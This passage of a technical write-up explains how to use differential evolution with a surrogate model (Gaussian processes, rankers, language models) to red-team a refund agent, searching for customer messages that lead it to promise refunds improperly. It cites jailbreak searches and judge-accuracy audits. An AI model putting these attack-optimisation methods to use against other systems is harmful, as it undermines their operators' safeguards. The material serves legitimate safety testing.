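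Written features can have the same problem. Suppose the writer recognises five levels of urgency, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Once the population narrows to values between 0.70 and 0.78, every member rounds to 0.75. If the other features have narrowed as well, DE keeps proposing the same message at $4 a run. Repeated runs give a better estimate of that message's true risk, but DE would treat one lucky repeat as an improvement. The surrogate might also receive a score of 0 at 0.70 and 1 at 0.78, and fit a steep slope between them even though the text is the same.

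The tester can avoid this by rounding vectors before storing them, pooling the scores of identical texts and checking each trial for duplicates before testing it. STELLAR discards any new message whose embedding similarity to an existing message is above 0.8. That suits a search for many different failures, but it could remove the close variations that DE needs to refine a single message.

**One vector may produce several texts.** A language model that chooses its words partly at random can write different messages from the same features. STELLAR's text-generating model used a low but non-zero randomness setting for navigation. Even the diffusion mapping gives repeatable text only if the inference settings and batch size stay fixed and the final choice of words involves no randomness.

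This adds a second source of noise. Suppose one set of features can produce three equally likely refund messages, with true risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The average risk is 0.4, and if the judge gives only 0 or 1, the variance of a single score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Differences between the three messages account for 0.087 of that, or 36%. A surrogate given only the features cannot predict this part. The tester should therefore save the exact text with every score and reuse it in confirmation runs, instead of generating a new message from the vector.

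**Nearby vectors may produce prompts with unrelated meanings.** With a random projection, a small step can change several tokens, and nothing keeps the new tokens consistent with the rest of the prompt. A language model that writes prompts from features can also change the story when only urgency moves by one level, replacing a late parcel with a broken kettle. The surrogate would then attribute a change in risk to urgency when the kettle caused it. Giving the writing model the parent's message and asking it to alter only the changed features should help, but the text would then depend on the parent's message as well as the vector.

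A tester can check whether nearby vectors decode to similar texts without running the agent. The tester decodes 50 random vectors and a close neighbour of each, then compares the similarity of the paired texts with that of texts chosen at random. If the paired texts are no more similar than the random ones, a surrogate that takes the vector as input can learn little from it.

### Reading the vector or the text

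A surrogate that takes the vector as input can rank a trial prompt before anyone writes it. With three features, it also has few relationships to learn from the first 40 runs. But it cannot detect when the writer ignored an instruction or added a detail that matters. Coding unordered categories such as "hospital", "bar" and "restaurant" as 0, 1 and 2 makes the model treat a bar as lying between the other two. A separate yes-or-no input for each category avoids this but adds inputs.

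A surrogate that takes the decoded text as input scores the same message that the agent will receive. It gives identical texts identical predictions, so flat steps are not a problem for it, and it can learn from differences in wording. It is also the natural choice for EvoPrompt, which has no vector to use as input. But a small model usually takes text as an embedding of hundreds of numbers, and 40 noisy scores are very few for learning which of those numbers matter.

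The prompts also have to be written before the surrogate can rank them. At the prices used for the refund agent, a message with 500 input tokens and 60 output tokens costs $0.004, so each batch of 1,000 trials costs about $4, as much as one of the 160 search runs. A smaller writing model would cost less. The diffusion model took 25 seconds to decode 50 prompts on one graphics processor, so 1,000 would take a little over eight minutes.

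These costs are modest when a run costs $4 but hard to justify when it costs a few cents. A two-stage ranking could reduce them. One surrogate would rank 1,000 vectors, the tester would decode the best 100, and a second surrogate would rank those by their text. But the first stage would reject vectors whose features look harmless, even if their wording would have been risky.

### Whether a difference means anything

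DE loses its main advantage over adding random noise if the differences between candidates mean nothing once decoded.

Ordered features pass this test most easily. In the earlier example, b − c was (0.4, −0.4, 0.4), which means more urgent, less ambiguous and heavier on policy. When DE adds this difference to another message, it changes that message in the same way if the writer follows its instructions and the levels are about evenly spaced. Whether the change also raises the other message's risk depends on the agent. For example, urgency might raise the risk only when the customer is already vague about their purchase.

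Subtraction does not give meaningful results for unordered categories. If "hospital" is coded as 0, "bar" as 1 and "restaurant" as 2, adding half the difference between "restaurant" and "hospital" to "hospital" gives "bar", but only because of the order of the list. The follow-up to STELLAR swaps categories whole for a related reason, which is that blending their numbers could favour the values at the ends of the list. A DE tester can likewise copy the category from one of the selected candidates and use subtraction only for the ordered features.

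Vocabulary positions fail for the same reason as categories. Embeddings are better in principle because their distances reflect how tokens are used, but Wang and Yu's example shows that rounding can erase the difference.

For a random projection, the arithmetic survives the first stage intact because the mapping is linear:

A(a + F(b − c)) = Aa + F(Ab − Ac)

The mutant's embeddings are therefore an exact DE combination of the other three sets. Rounding then discards part of the result. A difference between two meaningless strings also doesn't correspond to any change a person could name. It could still point towards higher scores, but there is little evidence that it does. When Al-Lawati and colleagues reran ThinkTrap's CMA-ES search with 300,000 generated tokens, one DeepSeek model's average response grew by 227 and 142 tokens in two attempts and shrank by 9 in the third. Phi-4-reasoning's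 average response shrank in all three.

The diffusion mapping is not linear, so the same difference in noise may affect two texts differently. DE would also produce longer vectors than the diffusion model normally receives. If a, b and c are independent random vectors with variance 1 in each coordinate, the mutant has variance 1 + 2F² in each coordinate, which is 1.5 when F = 0.5. An ordinary noise vector of 752 numbers has a length very close to 27.4, while the mutant's would be about 33.6. Ordinary noise would almost never produce a vector that long. Rescaling each mutant to the usual length might solve this, but Al-Lawati and colleagues did not use DE, so their experiments don't test it.

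EvoPrompt's differences are the easiest for a person to read. They shrink as the prompts become more alike, much as DE's steps do, but their direction and size depend on the language model's output.

A direct test would be to run DE twice with the same budget, once normally and once with b − c replaced by a random vector of the same length. If both versions perform equally well, the differences add nothing. None of these studies made that comparison. A refund tester could try it first on a small model that costs almost nothing to run.

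Until someone does, ordered features are the safest choice for the refund agent. Differences between their values have a clear meaning, three features suit a population of 20, and the messages can sound like those of real customers. But DE will explore only the kinds of message those features describe, so the tester should choose the features after reading real complaints. Sorokin and colleagues similarly drew their style features from real requests to in-car assistants.

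## Training a surrogate on a few noisy risk scores

The refund tester's surrogate starts with 40 runs from which to learn how urgency, ambiguity and citing policy affect risk, and it has no more than 200 by the end of the search. Each run gives one score, a noisy sample of the message's true risk.

### How noise misleads the search

Suppose the agent promises a refund in 50% of its replies to a parent message and in 30% of its replies to a trial message. The judge scores a reply 1 if it promises a refund and 0 otherwise. DE should reject this trial, but it can compare only the judge's scores, not the underlying rates.

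| Outcome for the worse trial | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores higher than the parent | 15% | 16% |
| Ties with the parent | 50% | 20% |
| DE keeps it, if ties count | 65% | 36% |

Running each message five times removes many of the ties, but DE still keeps the worse message more than a third of the time. The extra runs also cut the number of messages the 160 search runs can cover from 160 to 32, less than two generations of 20. A rule that rejects ties would discard better trials more often. If the figures were reversed, so that the trial failed 50% of the time and the parent 30%, this rule would reject the better trial 65% of the time after one run each and 36% after five.

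Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much the responses of four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters vary. Each model answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with different random seeds and randomness settings, and a judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the responses to between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label.

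For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the request's most common label 92.5% of the time. This overstates how reliable one response is for red-teaming, because the model refused most requests almost every time. In all four models, requests that drew more compliance also had less stable labels. With a yes-or-no judge, the variance of one score is f(1 − f), where f is the message's failure rate. The variance is 0.01 for a message that fails 1% of the time and 0.25 for one that fails half the time. Scores are therefore noisiest for many of the messages whose comparison matters most to the search.

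### Errors that repetition does not remove

Some judge error is random. When Larsen's judge labeled identical texts more than once, the labels differed in 0.4% of pairs of Llama responses and 3.6% of pairs of Qwen 2.5 responses. Averaging over more runs reduces this error.

Consistent errors are harder to deal with. True risk is the average of the judge's scores, so if the judge always mistakes a certain kind of reply for a promise, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The tester can detect this only by comparing the judge's scores with people's scores.

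Several recent studies have made that comparison. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested jailbreaks on frontier models for the research organisation FAR.AI and checked their automatic scoring against 600 human labels. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audited a judge that scores agents with memory, *SARSteer* (2025) one that scores models that take spoken input, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) one that scores responses to reworded and translated requests. The rates below for these last three studies are calculated from the error and label counts each one reports.

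| Study | Responses checked | Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 600 | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 13% | 13% |

Judges in the same study can err in opposite directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, one by as much as twenty to one, while another mostly raised false alarms. A tester therefore can't use an error rate measured on someone else's judge.

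In all 43 false alarms in *SARSteer*, the model refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly, but the judge flagged the response because of its topic. A refund judge could make the same mistake when the agent declines a refund and then explains at length how refunds work.

A judge that makes many errors can still rank prompts correctly if its error rates are the same for every prompt. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured, a prompt with a true failure rate of 30% would average a score of 0.25, and one with a true failure rate of 50% would average 0.39. But their scoring missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and only 11% in cybersecurity. If the false-alarm rate were 2.3% in both, a biology prompt with a true failure rate of 50% would average 0.35 and a cybersecurity prompt with a true failure rate of 40% would average 0.37, so a surrogate trained on those scores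 could not learn the correct order.

A search also makes judge errors more common among its best results, because it selects for high scores whether or not they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, all from four open-weight models under various attacks. People agreed that only 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. Averaging the judges didn't solve the problem, since they often failed on the same responses. One of the attacks tries many variations of a prompt and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest apparent success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

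This test was deliberately hard, because the first judge had removed the obvious refusals. Judges do better on less selected material. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared judges' and people's severity scores for final responses on a balanced sample of 80 examples. The correlation was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.78 between one person and another. The refund tester can probably trust the judge on most of the first 40 replies, but should read the highest-scoring replies during the search before the surrogate learns from them.

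### Graded scores and the shortage of failures

A yes-or-no judge gives the same 0 to a firm refusal and to a reply that almost promises a refund. A graded judge scores them differently, so the surrogate can learn from the difference before the first clear failure.

Graded scores are also usually less noisy. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of f, the variance can't exceed f(1 − f), and it reaches that limit only when every score is 0 or 1. For a message with a true risk of 0.3, yes-or-no scores would have a variance of 0.21, but if its replies scored 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 equally often, the variance would be about 0.03.

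However, the same average can describe very different behaviour. A true risk of 0.3 might mean a clear promise in 30% of replies, or a slightly vague reply every time. The border between categories also adds noise. With three categories, the labels for Larsen's four models changed on an average of 24.9% of requests. This fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

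The cut-off for counting a response as a failure also matters. The judge in *RASET* (2026), a study of attacks on open-weight models, gave harmful responses a quality score. Accepting only the top score eliminated false alarms but missed harmful responses that weren't fully detailed. The refund tester can postpone this choice by training the surrogate on the graded scores and applying a cut-off only when counting failures.

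Grading doesn't help if nearly every reply is a flat refusal. Larsen's Llama model refused 83.1% of the time, gave partial help 10.9% and complied 5.9%, according to its first judge. If 5.9% of the refund agent's replies were failures, the first 40 runs would contain two or three failures on average, with a 9% chance of none. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of none would be 67%.

A surrogate trained on 40 zeros predicts zero everywhere, and on most measures it would look accurate. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of the same problem in a judge, which agreed with the human label on 72% of 54 cases but identified none of the 11 risky ones correctly. Labeling every case safe would have produced 80% agreement. If the first 40 scores are all close to zero, the tester needs a more sensitive judge, better starting messages or more random testing before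 a surrogate is worth training.

### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process (GP) predicts a new message's risk from its similarity to messages already tested, and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The tester first standardises the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that an average score becomes 0. A function called a kernel then measures the similarity of two messages. A common choice is

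k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the two messages' feature vectors and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity fades. Identical messages have a similarity of 1. With ℓ = 0.3, messages 0.2 apart have a similarity of 0.80, and messages 0.73 apart have a similarity of 0.05.

The predicted mean and variance for a new message are

μ = k′(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ² = 1 − k′(K + s²I)⁻¹k

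Here y is the list of standardised scores, k is the list of similarities between the new message and each tested message, and k′ is k written as a row. K is the table of similarities among the tested messages, s² is the variance of the noise in one score, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The mean is a weighted sum of past scores, with generally more weight on messages similar to the new one. K keeps a cluster of near-duplicates from counting as many independent pieces of evidence. Adding s² accounts for noise, so the GP doesn't fit any single score exactly.

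With only one tested message, the matrices become ordinary numbers. If that message's standardised score is +0.4 and the noise variance is 0.1, a new message with similarity k to it has a predicted mean of 0.4k/1.1 and a predicted variance of 1 − k²/1.1.

| Similarity to the tested message | Predicted mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

For the similar message, the GP predicts a risk somewhat above average, with less uncertainty than before. For the dissimilar one, it predicts almost exactly the average, and the uncertainty stays at its original level. If the scores had a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.25, then the tested message scored 0.25, and the predictions are 0.22 for the similar message and 0.15 for the dissimilar one.

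A noise variance of 0.1 is low for single yes-or-no scores. Suppose the messages' true risks average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and so a variance of 0.04. The noise in one score has an average variance of about 0.09. If the scores are rescaled so that the true risks have a variance of 1, the noise variance s² is about 2. The prediction at similarity 0.8 would then be only 0.11, with a variance of 0.79, so one run would give the GP very little information.

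Five runs of the same tested message would reduce that variance to 0.54. Five different messages, run once each, would reduce it to 0.42 if each had a similarity of 0.8 to the new message and 0.64 to the others. The GP averages out noise across neighbouring messages, so repeating every message five times is a poor use of the search budget. The tester can run most messages once and save repeats for close decisions and confirmation.

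The standard GP assumes normally distributed noise of equal size everywhere. Yes-or-no scores break both assumptions, and graded scores with many zeros don't fit them much better. The GP's predicted variance is then only a rough guide to its uncertainty, but it is still useful in rules such as expected improvement, which weigh high predictions against uncertain ones.

### Other models that fit in a small budget

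A radial basis function network also predicts from distances. It places a bump at each tested message, or at a selection of them, and adds the bumps together:

h(x) = w₁φ(d₁) + w₂φ(d₂) + … + wₙφ(dₙ)

Here dᵢ is the distance from x to the i-th centre, φ sets the shape of each bump, and the weights w are fitted to the training scores. With a bump at every message, the network can reproduce all 40 scores exactly, including their noise, unless the tester penalises large weights. The network also doesn't provide a variance for its predictions by itself.

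A small neural ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that start from different random weights, and the spread between their predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. A network with three inputs and one layer of ten units has 51 adjustable numbers to fit to 40 scores. With a 768-number text embedding as input, it has 7,701. Networks this flexible may make very similar predictions for a message even when the training scores provide no real information about it.

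A classifier predicts a category, such as whether a trial will beat its parent. This matches DE's decision but discards the size of the difference. With only two failures among 40 replies, the classifier also has almost no examples of one class.

A ranker learns which of two messages should score higher. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) defines a ranker's basic error as the share of pairs with yᵢ > yⱼ for which the model gives h(xᵢ) ≤ h(xⱼ). In practice, a ranker trains on a smooth version of this error, because the share changes in jumps.

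Comparing messages in pairs makes a small dataset look much larger, since 40 messages form 780 pairs. *A Pairwise Comparison Relation-assisted Multi-objective Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search Method* (2024) trains a classifier on pairs for this reason when searching for neural network designs. But the pairs still come from only 40 scores, and one misleading score affects 39 pairs. Tied pairs also give a ranker no information about order. If 38 messages score 0 and two score 1, only 76 of the 780 pairs are untied. Untied pairs can also be wrong. If the two messages in the earlier example, with true risks of 0.5 and 0.3, are each run once, 30% of untied results would rank them in the wrong order.

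*Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy* (2012) uses a ranker that depends only on the order of the tested points, so stretching or compressing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect it. This is a clear advantage of rankers when a judge's score of 0.6 is reliably worse than its 0.3 but not necessarily twice as bad.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of surrogate matters. *A RankNet-Inspired Surrogate-Assisted Hybrid Metaheuristic for Expensive Coverage Optimization* (2025) compared four surrogates on six problems. A neural ranker had the best average rank, 1.25, and the radial basis network came last. *Which Surrogate Works for Empirical Performance Modelling?* (2019) used surrogates to predict how well differential evolution would perform with different settings. A radial basis network's predictions were numerically close to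 the real results but put similar settings in the wrong order. Support vector regression predicted the values poorly but preserved their order about as well as its competitors. Neither study used prompts or risk scores.

For the refund agent's three features, a GP is a sensible first choice because it models noise explicitly, has few settings to fit and gives a variance for each prediction. A ranker is useful for comparison, especially if the judge's scale is uneven.

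### Language models as surrogates

*Large Language Models as Surrogate Models in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hao, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) replaces the trained surrogate with a language model. The prompt lists the feature values and scores of tested candidates, followed by the feature values of a new one. Without further training, the model either predicts the new candidate's score or classifies it as "better" or "worse".

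One of their experiments is close to the refund tester's method. A version of DE made three trials for each parent, and the language model chose which one to evaluate. Choosing by predicted number gave significantly better results than choosing at random on all eight test problems, which had five or ten variables. Choosing by category did so on only three. In a separate test, models picked the better half of a set of new candidates. With number predictions, 61% to 67% of Llama 3 8B's picks were correct, while its category predictions did no better than guessing.

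Hao and colleagues also ran complete searches with 300 evaluations, close to the refund tester's budget. The version that used Llama 3 8B's number predictions had the second-best average rank of nine methods, ahead of Bayesian optimisation with a GP. The test problems were all noise-free mathematical functions, and the language models were small and from 2024, so the results don't show how well a current model would work with noisy risk scores.

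Hao and colleagues warn that language models may handle numbers poorly and run more slowly than simple surrogates. Fifty predictions with five variables, using prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, took 20 to 30 seconds on two graphics cards. At $5 per million tokens, 1,000 predictions from prompts of 3,500 tokens would cost $17.50, more than the cost of four runs of the refund agent. Billing the repeated history at a tenth of that price would cut the cost to about $1.75.

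Showing the model the messages themselves may be the more promising use in red-teaming. A language model might correctly predict that an appeal to a recent bereavement would put pressure on an agent, even if none of the first 40 messages contained one. Hao and colleagues suggested non-numerical data for future work but did not test it. A tester could try it on the first 40 messages with little effort before relying on it to choose runs.

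### What the surrogate reads

Simple measurements of the text are a compromise between the three written features and a text embedding of hundreds of numbers. Larsen used eight, including average word length and the numbers of words and sentences, to predict which requests the model would give unstable labels. Given one unstable and one stable request, the predictor ranked them correctly 73% of the time. It learned from 876 requests, almost 22 times as many as in the refund tester's first sample.

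The surrogate could also take a guard model's hidden states as input. A guard model is a small language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and its hidden states are the numbers it computes internally to do this. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers train simple classifiers on a model's internal states to detect unsafe output early. A black-box tester can't see the target's states, but can run an open guard model on each trial message and use the guard model's states instead. These may help to predict responses to dangerous requests. They are less likely to help with the refund agent, because guard models are trained to recognise harmful content, and a polite complaint about a kettle contains none.

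Embeddings and hidden states both need to be reduced to fewer dimensions before a GP can learn well from 40 scores. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most messages are about equally far apart, so the kernel can't distinguish near neighbours from distant ones. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and keeps only the first few. It doesn't need any scores, so the tester can fit it to thousands of messages that the agent never receives.

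Principal components follow the directions of greatest variation, which may have nothing to do with risk. Among refund messages, the largest differences might be between those about kettles and those about coats, while the wording that sways the agent varies only slightly. One solution is to combine the three written features with perhaps three to five principal components, and keep the components only if they improve predictions on held-out messages.

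### Choosing the first 40 prompts

The first sample should cover the whole range of each feature. Latin hypercube sampling does this by dividing each range into 40 equal slices and placing one message in every slice. Random values would leave about 36% of the slices empty. In *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) start their searches this way with five points per variable. For the refund agent's three features, that would be 15 messages. Forty is well above that, but their test functions had no noise.

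Even coverage works less well when failures are rare, because most of the 40 messages may fall in safe regions. The tester could adapt about ten messages from real complaints that led to doubtful replies, and spread the other 30 evenly. The adapted messages make it more likely that some scores are non-zero, but they also make the sample's average score unrepresentative, so the tester should not use it to estimate how often the agent fails.

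Starting with 40 different messages means that none is scored twice, so the noise can't be measured directly. The GP can estimate s² from how much the scores of similar messages differ, but with 40 points that estimate is rough. Rerunning two or three medium-scoring messages early in the search would help check it.

### Judging the surrogate by its ranking

Average error is a poor guide to whether a surrogate will help the search. Suppose 95 of 100 trials have a true risk of 0.02 and the other five have a risk of 0.40. A surrogate that predicts 0.02 for every trial has a mean squared error of only 0.007, but its predictions give no basis for choosing one trial over another. A second surrogate that overestimates every risk by 0.2 has a larger mean squared error, 0.04, but it ranks the five risky trials highest.

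In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate surrogates lead to better designs when the search relies on a fixed set of past results. They trained five kinds of surrogate with eight random seeds each, and measured each one's accuracy on high-scoring designs outside its training data. Low squared error was only weakly related to the quality of the final design, with rank correlations of 0.23 on a robot-design task and −0.24 on a DNA-sequence task. A measure of how well the surrogate identified the top designs was much more strongly related to final quality, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.52.

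Tan and colleagues compute that measure by averaging precision at k over all values of k. Precision at k is the share of the k candidates with the highest predictions that are also among the k with the highest real scores. A tester who plans to run only a few trials from each batch should care most about precision at small values of k.

With only 40 scores, the tester can't set many aside for testing, so each has to be used for both training and testing at different times. The tester could train on 39 scores, predict the remaining one and repeat this for all 40, but the resulting ranking can be misleading. A surrogate that has learned nothing will predict the average of the 39 training scores. That average is slightly lower when the hidden score is higher, so the predictions would rank the messages in exactly the reverse order.

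Hiding two messages at a time avoids this problem. The tester trains the surrogate on the other 38, checks whether it puts the hidden pair in the right order, and repeats this for every pair with different scores. All 780 fits run quickly because the GP is so small. The share of pairs ordered correctly is the pairwise accuracy, and guessing would give about 50%.

Hanawa and colleagues show roughly how high that accuracy needs to be. They built an artificial surrogate that compared each new candidate with its parent, with an error rate they could set. The search evaluated only the candidates that the surrogate predicted would beat their parents. At 50% accuracy, the surrogate gave no clear benefit over evaluating every candidate. On most of the six test functions, performance began to improve at about 60% accuracy and kept rising as accuracy increased. The artificial surrogate made its mistakes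 at random, whereas a real one may be wrong about a whole region of messages.

Forty points are too few to detect such a modest benefit. Even if all 40 scores were different, a useless surrogate's pairwise accuracy would fall between about 39% and 61% in 95% of samples. A measured accuracy of 60% could therefore come from a useless surrogate. With 200 scores, the range narrows to roughly 45% to 55%. Precision at k has the same weakness. If the tester compares the top eight predictions with the top eight scores, random guessing would produce 1.6 matches on average, and four or more about 4% of the time.

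Noise in the scores lowers the measured accuracy. If one message fails half the time and another 30% of the time, even a surrogate that predicts both true risks exactly would agree with only 70% of their untied single-run comparisons. A low result can therefore mean a poor surrogate, noisy scores or both. The tester should report the measured accuracy with its range, and repeat the test as scores accumulate. The test also measures accuracy only on messages like those already tested, while DE keeps generating new ones.

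### Learned score models in earlier prompt searches

*Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (2024) describes an attack that uses a surrogate to reduce the number of queries to a language model. QROA searches for text that makes the target model comply when added to a harmful request. Its surrogate is a small neural network that predicts each candidate's risk score, which measures how well the text works. The network trains on random samples of past candidates and their scores, which smooths out some of the noise in individual results. An upper-confidence-bound rule then selects candidates with high predictions, giving extra weight to uncertain ones. QROA doesn't use DE.

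A closer match to the refund tester's budget comes from harmless prompts. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization*, looked for instructions that improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Like the refund tester, they treat each evaluation as a noisy sample of a prompt's average score. Their method has four steps:

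1. An autoencoder, a model that converts text to numbers and back, turns 20 example prompts into vectors. The program adds random changes to the vectors and decodes the results to make a larger set of prompts.
2. Principal component analysis shortens the vectors.
3. The program evaluates a few prompts, normally the original examples, several times each. This provides the first training scores and an estimate of the noise.
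4. A surrogate that predicts both a mean and an uncertainty, such as a GP, chooses each further prompt to evaluate. The program retrains it after every new score.

In one experiment, the prompts told Claude 3.5 Sonnet how to detect fraudulent card transactions. The score was F1, which combines the share of frauds detected with the share of alarms that were correct. The table compares the surrogate with the best of three standard methods that divide evaluations among candidates without using similarity between prompts.

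| Candidate prompts | Evaluations | With surrogate | Best method without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 250 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 250 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

With 20 candidates, the surrogate did not help, because the budget allowed at least two evaluations of every prompt. It became useful when there were too many candidates to test each one properly. The refund tester has this problem, with thousands of possible trials and 240 runs. The surrogate's results varied more between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.037 compared with 0.025 for the best alternative at 200 candidates and 250 evaluations.

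Zhang and colleagues then extended the search beyond the fixed set of candidates. On a set of business optimisation problems with a budget of 1,000 model calls, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 37.4% of held-out problems using prompts chosen only from the fixed set. Reserving the last 200 calls to search for new prompts, guided by a surrogate trained on the earlier scores, raised this to 41.7%. Reserving 400 calls gave 40.6%, and searching the open space from the start gave 35.8%. A surrogate evidently needs a reasonable number of scores before it can guide a search to new prompts.

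These tasks were easier for the surrogate to learn from than red-teaming would be. Each fraud score covered ten transactions and each optimisation score covered five problems, so a single evaluation already averaged out some noise, and ordinary prompts often earned partial credit. If a refund agent refused 39 of the first 40 messages, the same surrogate would have far less to learn from.

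## Letting the surrogate decide which prompts are run

Plain DE makes one trial for each parent, and the tester runs them all. With a surrogate, the tester can make ten trials per parent and run only those that look riskiest. In the refund example, the tester makes 200 trials in each of 20 generations and runs eight of them.

### The full loop

1. Write 40 messages that cover the range of each feature, run each once, and store its vector, exact text and score (40 runs).
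2. Train the surrogate on all the stored scores.
3. Take the 20 highest-scoring messages as the first population, breaking ties at random.
4. Make ten trials for each parent using DE's mutation and crossover. Drop any trial that would produce the same message as another trial or an earlier run.
5. Use the surrogate to predict each trial's risk and the uncertainty of that prediction. Combine the two into one number with a selection rule.
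6. Choose the eight trials with the highest numbers, taking at most one per parent. Write them out as messages and run them (8 runs).
7. Replace a parent if its trial scored at least as well. Keep all the other parents.
8. Add the eight scores to the training data, retrain the surrogate and return to step 4, until 20 generations are complete (160 runs in all).
9. Run the most promising messages again to confirm them (40 runs).

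This uses the full budget of 240 runs. The search screens 4,000 trials and runs 160 (4%) of them. Plain DE could consider only 160 trials with the same number of search runs.

A rough calculation shows how much screening might help. Suppose the true risks of the 200 trials average 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the surrogate's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with them. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the eight highest (the top 4%) lie on average about 2.15 standard deviations above the mean. The average true risk of those eight trials would then be about 0.15 + 0.3 × 2.15 × 0.2 = 0.28, almost twice the unscreened average. With a correlation of zero, screening would not help. It also helps less as the population converges, because the true risks vary less. If their standard deviation fell to 0.05, screening would add only 0.03.

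DE is barely needed for three features. If the writing model responds differently to only five levels of each, the surrogate could rank all 125 distinct vectors. The example therefore assumes finer levels. DE is more useful when there are too many combinations to list, or when the surrogate takes text as input and the tester has to pay to have each trial written.

The loop resembles Bayesian optimisation, which also trains a surrogate and uses a selection rule to choose the next test. According to *Surrogate Assisted Evolutionary Algorithm for Medium Scale Expensive Multi-Objective Optimisation Problems* (2020), the main difference is that an evolutionary algorithm replaces the usual optimiser. Bayesian optimisation normally searches the whole space for the best value of the selection rule, while the DE loop considers only the trials that its current population can produce. The DE loop is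 therefore less likely to test prompts at a false peak far from that population.

### What happens to the trials that never run

Each generation leaves 192 trials without a score. The cautious policy is to discard them, so that a trial can replace its parent only if its score has been measured. Ren, Guo and colleagues do this in the global part of their search (*Enhancing hierarchical surrogate-assisted evolutionary algorithm for high-dimensional expensive optimization via random projection*, 2021). They evaluate only the trial with the best predicted score, and it replaces its parent only if its measured score is better.

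This keeps false predictions out of the population, but it also makes the population change more slowly. At least 12 of the refund tester's 20 parents stay the same in each generation, so DE keeps building trials from many of the same differences between parents.

The alternative is to let a trial replace its parent based on its predicted risk. The whole population can then change in every generation without extra tests, but one bad prediction can harm the search in later generations. Suppose the surrogate predicts a risk of 0.50 for a message whose true risk is 0.05, and that message replaces a parent with a measured score of 0.30. A later trial that scores 0.40 when tested would fail to replace it. The overrated parent would also produce similar messages, which the surrogate would probably overrate for the same reason.

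Hao, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Un-evaluated Solutions May Be Valuable in Expensive Optimization*, propose a compromise in which DE's parents and best member always have measured scores, but the other vectors in the mutation formula can be promising candidates that nobody has evaluated. With a population of 50, the search evaluates the candidate with the best prediction and makes the top 25 available for the next generation's mutations. A wrong prediction can therefore produce a poor trial but can't replace a measured parent.

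They tested this on four functions with 20 and 50 variables and a budget of 500 evaluations. With the same rand/1 mutation, DE performed significantly better when it used the unevaluated candidates. They also tried the idea with an algorithm that samples new candidates from a statistical model of good ones. Using the promising candidates without evaluating them worked best. Evaluating all of them came second, because it used up the budget in fewer generations, and leaving them out came third.

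The refund tester could do the same by keeping the ten best unrun trials for one generation and drawing a, b and c from 30 vectors instead of 20. The benefit might be smaller than in these experiments, which added only one measured candidate per generation, whereas the refund tester adds eight.

Measured scores can mislead too, since a trial may replace a better parent after a single lucky run. After retraining, the tester could compare the surrogate's predictions for the trial and its parent instead of their raw scores. Both messages are in the training data by then, and a GP would pull a lucky score toward the scores of similar messages. This relies on the surrogate more than the cautious policy does, but only for messages with at least one real score.

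### Choosing between a safe trial and an uncertain one

Let μ be a trial's predicted risk and σ the standard deviation of that prediction, both on the judge's scale from 0 to 1. Here σ measures uncertainty about the true risk and excludes the random variation of a single run. Three selection rules are common:

- Highest prediction ranks trials by μ alone.
- Upper confidence bound ranks them by μ + κσ, where the tester chooses κ. A larger κ gives more weight to uncertainty.
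- Expected improvement ranks them by (μ − best)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − best)/σ.

In the third rule, "best" is the highest risk found so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The formula gives the average amount by which a trial's true risk would exceed the best, counting any shortfall as zero. Engineers often minimise a quantity instead of maximising it, so they use μ − κσ, called the lower confidence bound.

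Suppose the highest risk found so far is 0.40. A safe trial closely resembles earlier messages and has a predicted risk of 0.42 with σ = 0.05. An uncertain trial has a predicted risk of 0.30 with σ = 0.20.

| Rule | Safe trial | Uncertain trial | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction | 0.42 | 0.30 | Safe |
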